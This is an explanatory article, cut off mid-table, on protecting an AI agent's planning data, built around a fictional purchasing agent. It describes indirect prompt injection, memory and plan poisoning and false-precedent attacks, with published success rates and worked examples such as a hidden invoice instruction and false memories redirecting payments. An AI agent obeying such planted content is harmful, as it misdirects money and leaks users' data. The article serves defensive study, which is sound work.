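# Protecting the data that AI agents plan from: integrity checks, version control and scanning for adversarial content

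## How an agent's plan depends on data

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out steps with tools. It can search a database, read an email, run a program or send a payment. An agent that gets a fact wrong may act on it before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), attributes agents' greater potential for harm to what they can do and to their access to tools and data.

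The planner is the part of an agent that turns a goal and the available data into a sequence of actions. In most current agents, the planner is the language model. Its planning data is everything it reads when deciding what to do, including documents, web pages, tool descriptions and outputs, instruction files, memory and the stored plan. Unlike training data, which shaped the planner earlier, planning data reaches it while it works. Anyone who alters planning data can therefore change what the agent does without changing the model.

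For example, a company might delegate its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent reads a supplier directory with each supplier's bank account number, a policy wiki with the spending rules, and the emails in which invoices arrive. It also has descriptions of its tools, including one that sends payments, and a memory of notes from earlier jobs. Every Monday, someone in the finance department asks it to pay the invoices that are due.

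### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and most others use the same cycle. The agent software first assembles a prompt, the text it sends to the model. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single user request.

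Monday's request is the purchasing agent's goal. The planner reads it together with the tool descriptions and its notes, then drafts a plan to open the inbox, check each invoice against the policy, look up the supplier's account and pay. It calls the email tool, which returns two invoices and a message in which a warehouse manager disputes one of the deliveries. With this new observation in the prompt, the planner revises the plan to pay one invoice and ask a person about the other.

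The model keeps nothing between queries, so the software must resend the history each time. In Codex, each new prompt within a request begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged, so an email the agent opened at its third step is still in the prompt at its thirtieth. When the prompt grows too long, Codex compacts it, replacing the full history with a shorter list of items. Compaction may drop a sentence that an attacker planted, or it may preserve the sentence's meaning in a summary that no longer shows where it came from.

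### What the planner reads, and when

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) write the planner's context at any moment as c = (p, d, k, h), where p is the user's request, d is external data such as web pages, k is static knowledge, including the agent's standing instructions, and h is the interaction history. They add a fifth element, P, for agents that keep an explicit plan. An attacker may corrupt any of these elements, and the opportunities to do so differ because they arrive at different times.

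| Planning data | When it reaches the planner | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Usually before the user's request, in every session | The company's standing rules for handling invoices |
| Tool descriptions | Before the request, or when the agent looks a tool up | The text explaining what the payment tool does |
| Memory | At the start of a session, or when the agent searches it | Notes on suppliers and past payments |
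| Retrieved documents and web pages | In mid-task, when a tool fetches them | The policy wiki and the supplier directory |
| Other tool outputs | In mid-task, after each call | Invoice emails, payment confirmations |
| Stored plan | From the first draft to the end of the task | The list of invoices still to check and pay |

Much of this is in place before the user types anything. A Codex prompt opens with a system message, the tool definitions and the agent's instructions. These are followed by the permissions, any instructions the user keeps in files, a description of the working environment, and then the user's request. Even the early material can change during a conversation. Many agents get tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools partway through.

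Agents increasingly load less data at the start of a session. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) recommends that developers keep instruction files short and let the agent fetch detailed guides, and some full tool definitions, only when it needs them. This saves space, but a check that runs only at the start will miss whatever the agent loads later. According to the same guide, users of the coding agent Claude Code once saved notes to memory with a keystroke, but the agent now saves what seems relevant on its own. This removes a human check on what enters memory, although the keystroke was not designed as one.

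### Why a language model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Older software has a version of this problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat whatever arrives in a given slot as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process marks some tokens as instructions and others as data. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

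*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the difficulty to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others, because all the tokens in the prompt pass through the same one. Labels such as "system" or "user" are also tokens in the prompt. Training teaches the model to give these labels weight, and it usually does, but nothing in the architecture forces it to.

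Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a proof. A model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The word "pay" becomes the same vector whether the finance department wrote it in the agent's instructions or a stranger wrote it in an email. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

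P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98 the best possible guess is still wrong once in a hundred times. From this, and from the fact that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that selects tool calls, Pant and colleagues derive that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee complete protection.

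The proof relies partly on an assumption. Overlap follows from the shared vocabulary for the initial vectors, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the richer representations deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has already modified each vector. The theorem rules out a guarantee of zero errors, but the error rate can still be very small, and the theorem doesn't estimate how often an attack will work. It also doesn't cover designs that enforce separation by construction, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or an external program that decides which tool calls may go ahead. For example, ordinary code can refuse every payment above £20,000, regardless of how an email is worded.

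Partial measures can still improve the separation between instructions and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but says they don't create a hard boundary. Training models on explicitly marked text goes further. *LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language for this, and models trained on it executed the right instruction more than 83% of the time, far more often than models without that training. At that rate, an agent that pays invoices could still fail to follow the right instruction on many of them.

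Even if someone built a model that never mistook data for an instruction, the purchasing agent would still look up an account number in the directory and send money to that account, because the directory's purpose is to supply account numbers.

### Three ways to change a plan

Corrupted data can add an instruction, falsify a fact that a sound plan depends on, or supply a false precedent or a false record of steps already taken. These are all forms of data poisoning, which means placing false or malicious content in data that an AI system will learn from or read.

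**An added instruction.** Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. An invoice might carry a line in white type on a white page telling the agent to forward all open invoices to an outside address. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give a compact description. Let I stand for the genuine instructions, T for trusted data, U for untrusted data and A for what the attacker slips into U. The injection succeeds when

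LLM(I, T, U + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, T, U)

that is, when the model behaves almost as it would if the attacker's text had been among its instructions all along.

*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) shows that an attacker can manipulate an agent with a false claim instead of an instruction. It compares two notices on a website that sells flights for £100. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, and the other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter that looks for commands may catch the first notice, but the second contains no command. If the refund promise is false, the second notice can still lead an agent looking for the cheapest ticket to buy the £100 one, even though the agent reasons well from the information it has.

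The false fact may also be about where something came from. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an attacker sends an email whose body contains punctuation resembling the start of a second email, which appears to come from a trusted colleague. The email program treats all of it as body text, but the model interprets it as two messages. In the notation above, the result resembles LLM(I, T + A, U), because the attacker's text has moved into the trusted data. The agent carries on with the user's own task but uses the attacker's values. Choi and colleagues class this as a kind of indirect prompt injection, whereas Schlichtkrull reserves that term for planted instructions. The narrower usage is more helpful to a defender, because a tool that detects commands will not detect a false statement. The case studies in *MetaPI* (2026), a method for building tests of prompt injection, illustrate how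 an agent can recognise content as external and still act on a malicious value within it.

**A false precedent or a false record.** Some agents store accounts of tasks that went well and consult the most similar ones when a new task comes in. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted false accounts in such a store. Each described a plausible task completed with an unsafe shortcut, such as skipping a validation step, and labelled the shortcut safe. When a similar task came up, the agent retrieved the planted account and imitated it. Their demonstration relied on an agent that runs code it finds in documentation, which a careful operator would forbid, but an attacker could use any route into the store. The purchasing agent, for example, might retrieve a false record that it had previously paid a certain supplier without matching the invoice to an order and that no problems had followed.

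A false record can change what an agent does in its current task. Choi and colleagues got coding agents to accept a proposed change to a program without reviewing it by planting text that looked like the output of a tool the agent had already run. Patlan and colleagues edited the stored plan itself. Their target, the web-browsing agent Agent-E, checks its plan against the user's request after every step, and it tended to reject additions unrelated to the task. A chain of plausible additions misled it more easily. For example, they added three steps to a plan to search for a recipe: search for nearby restaurants serving the dish, look up the user's address to find the closest one, and send that address to an outside site.

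### One altered account number

An agent can act on a falsified fact without any step looking like an attack. For example, someone gets into the supplier directory and changes the account listed for Harland Packaging from one ending in 9026 to one ending in 4471.

On Monday the agent receives its usual request. It opens the inbox and finds an invoice from Harland for £14,200, which matches a purchase order. It then checks the policy wiki, which allows payments below £20,000 without a second approval. The wiki also has a sensible rule against fraud, which is that the account number must come from the directory, never from the invoice. The agent looks up Harland in the directory and finds an account ending in 4471. The planner passes this number to the payment tool, which reports success, and the agent tells the finance department that it has paid Harland.

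Each step was correct given the data. The model did not confuse data with instructions, and the agent reached the corrupted record by following the rule against fraud. A better planner would have done the same unless it had reason to doubt the directory. At the end of the session, the agent wrote a note to its memory: "Harland Packaging, account ending 4471, payment successful."

### Four questions about integrity

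The directory lost integrity, the property that only those entitled to change data have changed it, and only in ways they intended. Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an essay from August 2025, adds that every transformation of the data should be verifiable throughout the data's life. The essay uses the word broadly, to include accuracy and features as different as checksums and the undo button. That breadth does no harm for a general reader, but a builder who asks only whether the data "has integrity" is likely to install one measure and assume it covers every kind of integrity.

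A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data and that changes if the data changes. A digital signature is a value made with a private key that lets others check who approved the data and that it is unaltered. A scanner is a program or model that inspects content for signs of attack before the agent reads or stores it. Version control keeps earlier states of the data so an operator can restore one.

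| Question | Measure that addresses it | Effect on the altered Harland record |
|---|---|---|
| Is the data unaltered? | A hash, compared with one from an earlier, trusted moment | Reveals the change, unless the attacker could also replace the reference hash |
| Who vouches for it? | A digital signature | Exposes an outsider's edit; passes the edit of an authorised clerk whom a forged letter deceived |
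| Is its content safe? | A scanner | Probably nothing: the new number is as well formed as the old one |
| Can a change be undone? | Version control | Restores the account ending in 9026 once somebody notices; does not bring back the £14,200 |

A valid signature identifies the signer and also shows that the data has not changed since signing, so signatures overlap with integrity checks. Otherwise, the measures are poor substitutes for each other. A signed wiki page may contain a planted instruction if its author pasted in text from elsewhere. A page that passes the scanner may have come from anyone. Version control keeps poisoned versions along with clean ones, and someone still has to identify the poisoned ones.

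None of the four measures establishes that an account number belongs to Harland. That takes evidence from outside the directory, such as a call to a phone number the company already had. Scanning comes closest because it examines content, but a false statement can look the same as a true one.

### One session or many

How long an attack lasts depends on where the corrupted content is stored. If it exists only in the prompt, it disappears when the session ends. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a case similar to the purchasing agent's, in which an email falsely states that the user prefers outgoing invoices to be forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory that acts on this email may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the prompt.

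This is memory poisoning: getting malicious or false content into an agent's lasting memory, so that it affects later tasks. Yang and colleagues describe the cycle that makes it possible. Before session t, the agent retrieves from the memory M that the previous session left behind whatever seems relevant to the new request x:

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

It then does its work. Afterwards it updates the memory with the record τ of everything that happened in the session, including what its tools returned:

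M(t) = U(M(t−1), τ(t))

Here ρ is the retrieval method and U is the memory system's write operation, which may include summarising, merging and linking. An attacker who controls one tool output in one session can plant content in τ, and from there it can reach M and later prompts. The planted entry may stay in the store and be retrieved again. The agent may also act on it and write a new entry about having done so, in which case deleting the original is no longer enough.

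*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an entry written to memory weeks earlier can return to the prompt and steer what the agent does now. In agent tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), models that retrieved a poisoned memory relevant to the task acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. Poisoned entries can also affect other users. Patlan and colleagues report that researchers could redirect other users' transactions on ElizaOS, an agent platform for cryptocurrency, by planting instructions in a conversation history that several users shared.

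A case at Cisco shows that an attack can enter through ordinary development work. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article by one of the researchers for the software security organisation OWASP, describes a developer who copies a code repository, lets Claude Code help, and approves the installation of some missing packages. Malicious content spread from the project to the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, and influenced its behaviour in other projects and after reboots. Anthropic has since closed this particular path by removing user memories from the system prompt.

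Corrupted data can also persist outside the agent's memory. The altered account number in the supplier directory will misdirect every payment to Harland until someone corrects it. An email containing false information can also keep affecting the agent if it stays in an inbox that the agent searches again. The false account number is now in both the directory and the purchasing agent's own note. After the finance department restores the account ending in 9026 to the directory, the note will still record a successful payment to 4471.

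## Mapping the data sources and who can change them

A map of the agent's data would have shown the finance department that Harland's false account number was also in the agent's own notes. Mapping comes first because a builder can't put a check on a source nobody has listed.

For each source the planner reads, the builder writes down who can change it, how its content arrives, how long the content lasts and which actions it can influence. Logged prompts are the best place to start. An architecture diagram shows the sources somebody meant to connect, whereas a prompt contains what actually reached the model. The builder can take a few long sessions and work out where each passage came from. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this:

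| Source | Who can write to it | How long content lasts | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice emails | Anyone who knows the address | While the message stays in the inbox | Pays a false invoice |
| Supplier directory | Finance clerks, and suppliers whose change requests they accept | Until someone corrects it | Pays a real invoice into a thief's account |
| Policy wiki | All employees | Until someone edits it | Skips a required approval |
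| Instruction files | The agent's developers | Every session | Mishandles every invoice |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the tool server | Until the server changes them | Sends payment details to an outsider |
| Memory | The agent, from anything it has read | Until someone deletes it | Reuses a false account number for months |
| Stored plan and session summaries | The agent, from anything in the prompt | The rest of the task, or longer if saved | Treats a disputed invoice as approved |
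| Messages from the warehouse's agent | That agent, and anyone whose text it reads | The rest of the session | Pays for goods that never came |
| Notes shared between offices | Users and agents at every office | Until someone deletes them | Misdirects payments at every office |
| Office calendar | All employees | Until someone edits it | Pays a few days late |

How content arrives determines where a check can go. The software can check an instruction file before the session starts, but it has to check an email inside the agent loop.

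The column for writers is the hardest to fill in because access permissions don't show everyone who can change a source. Only clerks can edit the directory, but they act on letters from suppliers, so an outsider who forges a convincing letter can change it too. A builder should list the people who can edit a source, add everyone who can edit anything that feeds it, and repeat until no new names appear.

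### Following untrusted data to an action

CSA recommends taint tracing to find out which actions a source can influence. The builder marks each point where untrusted data enters and follows the data through the workflow to every consequential action it could reach. CSA cites NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, which also describes a version that works while the agent runs. Once a session has received untrusted data, the software blocks sensitive tools or makes a person authorise them again. NVIDIA treats a tool as potentially sensitive if it needs the user's delegated authority, for example to make a purchase or send an email, or if it changes something physical.

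The purchasing agent receives an invoice email through an inbox that any stranger can send to. It takes the amount from the email and passes it to the payment tool. It also writes a note about the payment. Next week's session may load that note, so the email's contents can reach the payment tool again. The account number has a different origin, which may be a letter asking a clerk to update the directory.

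Text in the email could change the account number as well as the amount, because the planner fills in both values after reading the email, even though the account number is supposed to come from the directory. The builder can prevent this by having the payment tool accept a supplier's name instead of an account number and look up the account in the directory itself. Anyone who can edit the directory could still change the account number there.

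The more freely an agent chooses its steps, the less complete such a trace can be. At NVIDIA's level 1, a system makes its calls in a fixed order, and at level 2, the model picks between branches at fixed points. A builder can list every path at both levels. At level 3, the model may call any tool at any time and revise its own plan. An agent with six tools has more than 60 million possible sequences of ten calls. The purchasing agent is at level 3, where NVIDIA considers taint tracing "almost intractable" in the general case.

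At level 3, it is safest to assume that untrusted text can affect every action after it enters the prompt. Applied strictly, this assumption would require a person to authorise every payment, because every invoice arrives by email. Someone who has just approved forty routine payments will probably read the next one less carefully. NVIDIA treats manual approval of all sensitive tools as a last resort. For level 3, it also suggests taint tracing during the run and sanitising untrusted data as the agent retrieves it.

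### How outsiders write to memory

The inventory names the agent as the writer of its own memory, which is true but not much help to someone who has to protect it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels by which content gets in:

- **Explicit instruction.** Text in the prompt tells the agent to remember something, and the agent saves what the text specifies.
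- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save, say, relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the prompt reaches its limit or the session ends, the model summarises the history into memory.
- **Experience turned into procedure.** The agent finishes a task, judges the work reusable and saves it as a skill, a set of steps to follow next time.

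The attacker in this threat model can't edit the memory, the system prompt or the user's messages, and can only place text where the agent will read it.

Dash and colleagues trace the success of such attacks to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts: the criteria for saving are vague, and the compaction prompt doesn't distinguish trusted text from untrusted. The other five are in the surrounding software. Nothing checks an entry after the agent decides to save it and before it is stored. All sources share one context. An attacker can choose the length of a text so that it triggers compaction while the planted content is still present. Nothing inspects a new skill. Finally, an agent that refines its own skills counts every error-free run as a success, so it builds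 further steps on top of a planted one. A builder can do little about the two weaknesses in the model, but the other seven are design choices and belong in the map of the particular agent.

Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases, each spanning two sessions. In the first, the agent does an ordinary task with material that contains the attack, and a second model judges whether the planted content reached the agent's memory. In the second, the agent gets a related request, which tests whether a planted entry changes what it does. Dash and colleagues ran the cases on two agents with default settings, OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant) and Hermes (built by Nous Research). In the table, the first percentage is the share of attacks that reached memory, and the second is the share of those that later influenced the agent.

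| Attack class | Example | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | A web page tells the agent to remember that the user skips two-factor login | 18%, then 44% | 43%, then 86% |
| Conditional command | A document tells it to save an exemption if the user next answers "yes" | 68%, then 14% | 76%, then 93% |
| Repetition before compaction | A document says in several wordings that the login check is optional | 45%, then 11% | 85%, then 70% |
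| False fact | A network guide presents a password-stealing site as standard procedure | 8%, then 6% | 65%, then 42% |
| False precedent | A log of a past task includes fetching settings from the attacker's address | 32%, then 12% | 73%, then 35% |
| Poisoned skill | The agent turns a similar log into a reusable procedure | Has no such channel | 58%, then 62% |

Dash and colleagues call the first figure the attack success rate, although an entry that reaches memory may never affect an action. Multiplying the two figures for each class and averaging the results shows that about 5% of attacks worked from start to finish on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes.

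Both agents ran the same model, so the gap comes from the software around it. Dash and colleagues attribute it to memory design. Hermes saves more freely, compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters and loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it. This is plausible, but they didn't vary these settings one at a time. The absolute rates are a weaker guide to other agents, because the benchmark tested only GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark also supplied the attack as a block labelled untrusted instead of letting the agent fetch it.

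### The sources most often missed

A malicious tool description can steer the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. This risk is easy to miss because tool descriptions look like documentation. Someone outside the company often writes them and can change them without notice.

Configuration and instruction files can contain outsiders' content even when they are stored inside the company. A coding agent may pick up instructions from a repository that a developer has just copied, and skills downloaded from strangers can bring in outside instructions too. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, a CSA advisory on OpenClaw lists third-party skills and memory poisoning among its concerns. The advisory quotes a warning that granting such an agent broader capabilities "should be an intentional decision", not an unreviewed default. The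 map should therefore record default settings, including whether the agent may save memories without being asked.

The summaries an agent writes when its context fills rarely appear in a list of documents and owners, because no person writes them. But they may contain a stranger's claims without the source. Messages from other agents can also hide a source. If the warehouse's agent reads a courier's web page and tells the purchasing agent that a delivery has arrived, the courier's page belongs on the purchasing agent's map.

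The list of who can write to an agent's data grows most sharply when users share a store, such as the conversation history in the ElizaOS attack. MPBench excluded shared stores, so its rates don't cover them. A builder should find out whether the agent keeps a separate memory for each user or only labels each user's entries in a shared one.

A published list of risks can help the builder find data sources missing from the inventory. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* separates baseline risks, which apply to every agent, from those that come with a capability such as making payments. LatticeFlow's copy of the December 2025 version has 46 risks and 108 controls. One risk is tool poisoning, and one control is to treat all tool descriptions and outputs as untrusted input. Because the framework lists risks rather than data sources, the builder has to work out which row of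 the inventory each risk would come through. If a risk plainly applies but matches no row, the inventory is probably missing a source.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), which presents the framework, suggests keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps a register manageable but leaves out attacks too new to have been studied.

### Ranking the sources

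The builder now scores each source for the harm it could cause and for how easily an attacker could write to it. Khoo and colleagues use five-point scales for impact and likelihood, and judge likelihood partly by the access an attack requires. In their example of a web research agent, prompt injection from websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The imaginary company acts on risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. This leaves 10 of the 38 applicable risks, with 17 controls to put in place.

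Illustrative scores for the purchasing agent show a weakness in this rule:

| Source | Harm | Ease of writing | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5 | 4 | Record where each entry came from; never take account numbers from it |
| Supplier directory | 5 | 3 | Confirm each account change by phone; sign records; keep versions |
| Tool descriptions | 5 | 2 | Approve one version and compare its hash at every start |
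| Invoice emails | 4 | 5 | Scan them; match each invoice to an order |
| Policy wiki | 4 | 3 | Review edits; enforce payment limits in code |
| Office calendar | 1 | 3 | Keep versions |

With thresholds of 3 and 4, only memory and invoice emails would get checks. The supplier directory would get none, and the checks would not cover the attack that cost the company £14,200. A source that can cause the worst harm needs protection even when it is hard to write to.

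The number of checks on a source should depend on how much harm bad data in it could do, and the kind of check on how easily people can write to it. Strangers are supposed to write to the inbox, so signatures and edit reviews can't do much there, and the company has to inspect what arrives and limit what it can influence. The directory has few legitimate writers, so signatures and approvals are practical. Scanning alone would not be enough, even for the inbox. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection scanners on memory attacks, and the best one caught 84% of attacks with recognisable wording and 42.5% of those without.

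A change to the agent itself can lower several scores at once. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a "lethal trifecta" of untrusted inputs, access to privileged data and the ability to act externally. The purchasing agent has all three. If one agent read the inbox and passed only an invoice number and an amount to a second agent that could make payments, an email would have far fewer ways to do harm, although a false amount could still get through.

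### Signs of an incomplete map

If the company records everything the model receives, it can use the logs to find some of the sources missing from the inventory. A passage in a prompt that matches no row of the inventory came from a missing source, and so did an account number in a payment call that appears in none of the listed records. If an agent in a new session mentions something nobody has told it that day, it is reading a memory or a shared store that the inventory leaves out.

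The builder can also look for gaps in the map by putting a harmless, unique phrase in a test invoice and searching for it a week later. If the phrase turns up in the warehouse agent's messages, the map lacks a connection. Not finding it is weaker evidence that the map is complete, because a summary may have kept the meaning but changed the words.

The most costly sign that an agent is using another data source is a payment error that continues after the directory is corrected. If the directory again lists the account ending in 9026 but the next payment still goes to the one ending in 4471, the agent is getting the account number from a source other than the directory.

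## Judging the danger from experiments and incidents

Harland Packaging is an imaginary company, so its missing £14,200 isn't evidence of how often corrupted data misleads real agents. Researchers measure this by corrupting an agent's data on purpose and calculating the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from zero to almost 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in how much access the researchers gave the attacker and which stage of the attack they counted.

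### Changing the stored plan

Patlan and colleagues slipped extra steps into a recipe search using an attack they call plan injection. They tested two web-browsing agents that run on GPT-4o. Browser-use keeps a record of what it has done and decides one step at a time, while Agent-E works from a written plan. The attacker could write to that record or plan, but couldn't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's standing instructions.

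Agent-E ran each of 60 test cases five times. When the added step fitted the subject of the user's task, Agent-E gave the attacker's opinion on matters of taste in 94.7% of runs, but gave the attacker's wrong answer to factual questions in only 18.7%. It sent private data to an outsider in 35.6% of runs, rising to 53.3% when intermediate steps linked the added step to the user's goal. The "17.7%" increase reported in the paper's abstract is in percentage points; the relative increase is about 50%.

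Agent-E probably resisted false facts because it could see the right answer on the web. A purchasing agent can check an account number only against the directory, so the lower figure is little reason to think it would be as resistant.

A second test ran both agents on 45 web tasks while an attacker tried to get the user's name, address and date of birth. Without defences, plan injection and ordinary prompt injection both succeeded more than 80% of the time. Patlan and colleagues then put markers around web content and added a safety warning to the system prompt. Prompt injection became far less effective, but a single plan injection still worked in 46% of cases on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use.

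The paper's best-known claim is that plan injection succeeds up to three times as often as comparable prompt attacks. This can only be true of the defended agents, because both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against undefended ones, and a threefold difference is impossible at those rates. The defences were instructions to distrust web pages, but the false step was in the agent's own plan. The paper also uses "3x" for a different comparison, between false steps that are linked to the user's goal and false steps that aren't.

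### False memories in agents that move money

The same group had already studied the cryptocurrency platform ElizaOS in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that the platform's bots controlled more than $25 million in assets. Their first attack was a public reply on X asking the agent for money. The agent sent 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then on the real one. Marking such replies as untrusted data stopped this attack.

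It didn't stop false memories. The researchers used a Discord message to insert a false record into the memory that the agent shared across platforms. When a user later made an ordinary transfer request on X, the agent sent the test money to the attacker's account.

To measure how often the attacks succeed, the researchers built a benchmark called CrAIBench, with 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, and ran it on four models. They placed the attacker's text either in a tool's output (prompt injection) or in a passage the agent received as a retrieved memory (false memory). The success rate of prompt injection fell to nearly zero against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced model in the test. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the researchers presented the prompt injections in the most persuasive form known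 from earlier work and introduced the false memories with a neutral phrase. Telling the agent to get the user's confirmation before any payment also helped much less against false memories than against prompt injection.

Training worked better than warnings. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed more of its users' tasks while under attack. However, the test had only 31 single-step tasks, and an attacker who knew about the training might devise false memories unlike those in the examples.

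The 55.1% is the rate once a false memory is already in the prompt. CrAIBench doesn't test whether an attacker could get it there.

### Attackers who can only publish or send

Two earlier attacks began this line of research. Chen and colleagues' AgentPoison (2024) plants entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base that the agent retrieves when a request contains a certain trigger, so the attacker needs write access to that store. Dong and colleagues' MINJA (2025) requires only ordinary queries to the agent, but the attacker's and victim's agents must share a memory. Several studies from 2026 require neither write access nor shared memory. Their attackers can only put a document, email or web page where the agent will read it.

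Such an attack has to get through three stages. The agent must store the planted content, retrieve it in a later session and act on it:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

The 60% to 89% quoted earlier from *Hidden in Memory* is only the last factor, and applies only to tasks related to the planted memory. The researchers call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory does nothing until a relevant task comes up. They tested six models with 700 combinations of a document and an attacker's goal, then checked 400 of the goals in new sessions without the document. For goals that involved actions, the agents worked in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw.

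Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the planted memories about actions that it received, but the attack succeeded overall in only about 3% of cases, mainly because few of those memories were stored. When a separate program managed the model's memory, they reached the store in 5.5% of cases, and the program retrieved 94% of those for a related task. Across the six models, the overall success rate was 3% to 66% for actions and 41% to 74% for goals that affected only what the assistant said. The rate never exceeded 5% when the later task was unrelated to the planted memory.

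The researchers also tested live assistants with some of the attacks that had already worked in their own set-up. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. These results show that the problem also affects live products, but they aren't general success rates, because the researchers had picked attacks that worked.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested the situation closest to the purchasing agent's in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. An attacker sends an office assistant an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, an email falsely reports that a colleague has a new address, and the assistant later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. They ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models, after filling each memory with a simulated working week. The assistants stored the false content about 98% of the time and acted on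 it about 60% of the time.

Detection depended heavily on how the messages were worded. A ChatGPT-based detector caught 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. A supplier's letter about a new bank account would be in the second group.

In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse the web and keep a full record of each task. The attacker leaves text on one site, such as a shopping page, and the agent acts on it during a later task on another site, perhaps by posting a fake review. Restricting the agent to the site each task needs wouldn't prevent this, because the later task requires access to the second site.

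In about 280 pairs of tasks, the attacks' success rates ranged from 0% to 32.5%. The highest rate came from GPT-5-mini when the researchers made the browser unreliable by dropping 40% of clicks, reversing the scrolling and scrambling typed text. With a working browser, the same attack succeeded 3.6% of the time. Zou and colleagues conclude that "frustrated" agents are easier to manipulate, but there are two other explanations. The planted instruction applied only if the agent was having trouble, so breaking the browser also met the attacker's condition. Agents with the broken browser also took roughly twice as many steps, which gave them more chances to follow the instruction.

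The hardest test for the attacker is in Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. They filled each agent's store with 1,000 ordinary memories, including the correct answers to the test questions, so a planted memory had to compete with true ones. They used 300 tasks, four memory systems and three agent frameworks. In their attack, PipePoison, the attacker practices on their own copies of such systems and gets no feedback from the victim.

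An attack counted as successful if the agent's answer or actions served the attacker after the content had passed through all three stages. PipePoison succeeded in 73.4% of tasks on average when the attacker had rehearsed on the same kind of system, and in 58% to 64% when both the software and the models were unfamiliar. Without an attack, the agents gave the attacker's preferred result in 0.35% of cases, so chance explains almost none of these successes.

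PipePoison was developed because the three stages interfere with each other. In four older attacks, Zang and colleagues found that changes meant to make planted content easier to retrieve also made agents less likely to store it properly, reducing the rate of successful storage from 59.4% to 47.3%. Summarising then removed some of the cues that retrieval relied on. An attack can therefore do well at one stage and still fail as a whole, so a high rate for storage or retrieval alone isn't a good measure of danger.

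### Which results survive realistic conditions

Sceptics have good reason to discount some of these figures. Few outsiders can write directly to an agent's plan or memory. A planted entry has no competition in an empty store, but in a working agent it would compete with months of notes. Sunil and colleagues found that the MINJA attack became much less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries. Some attacks also need to insert the same content many times. Torres and colleagues say that Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through web pages, needs hundreds of copies and that simply removing duplicates would defeat it.

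| Study | What the attacker needs | What else is in the store | Stages tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patlan and colleagues on plans | Write access to the plan or record | No competing entries | Acting | 46% and 63%, with prompt defences |
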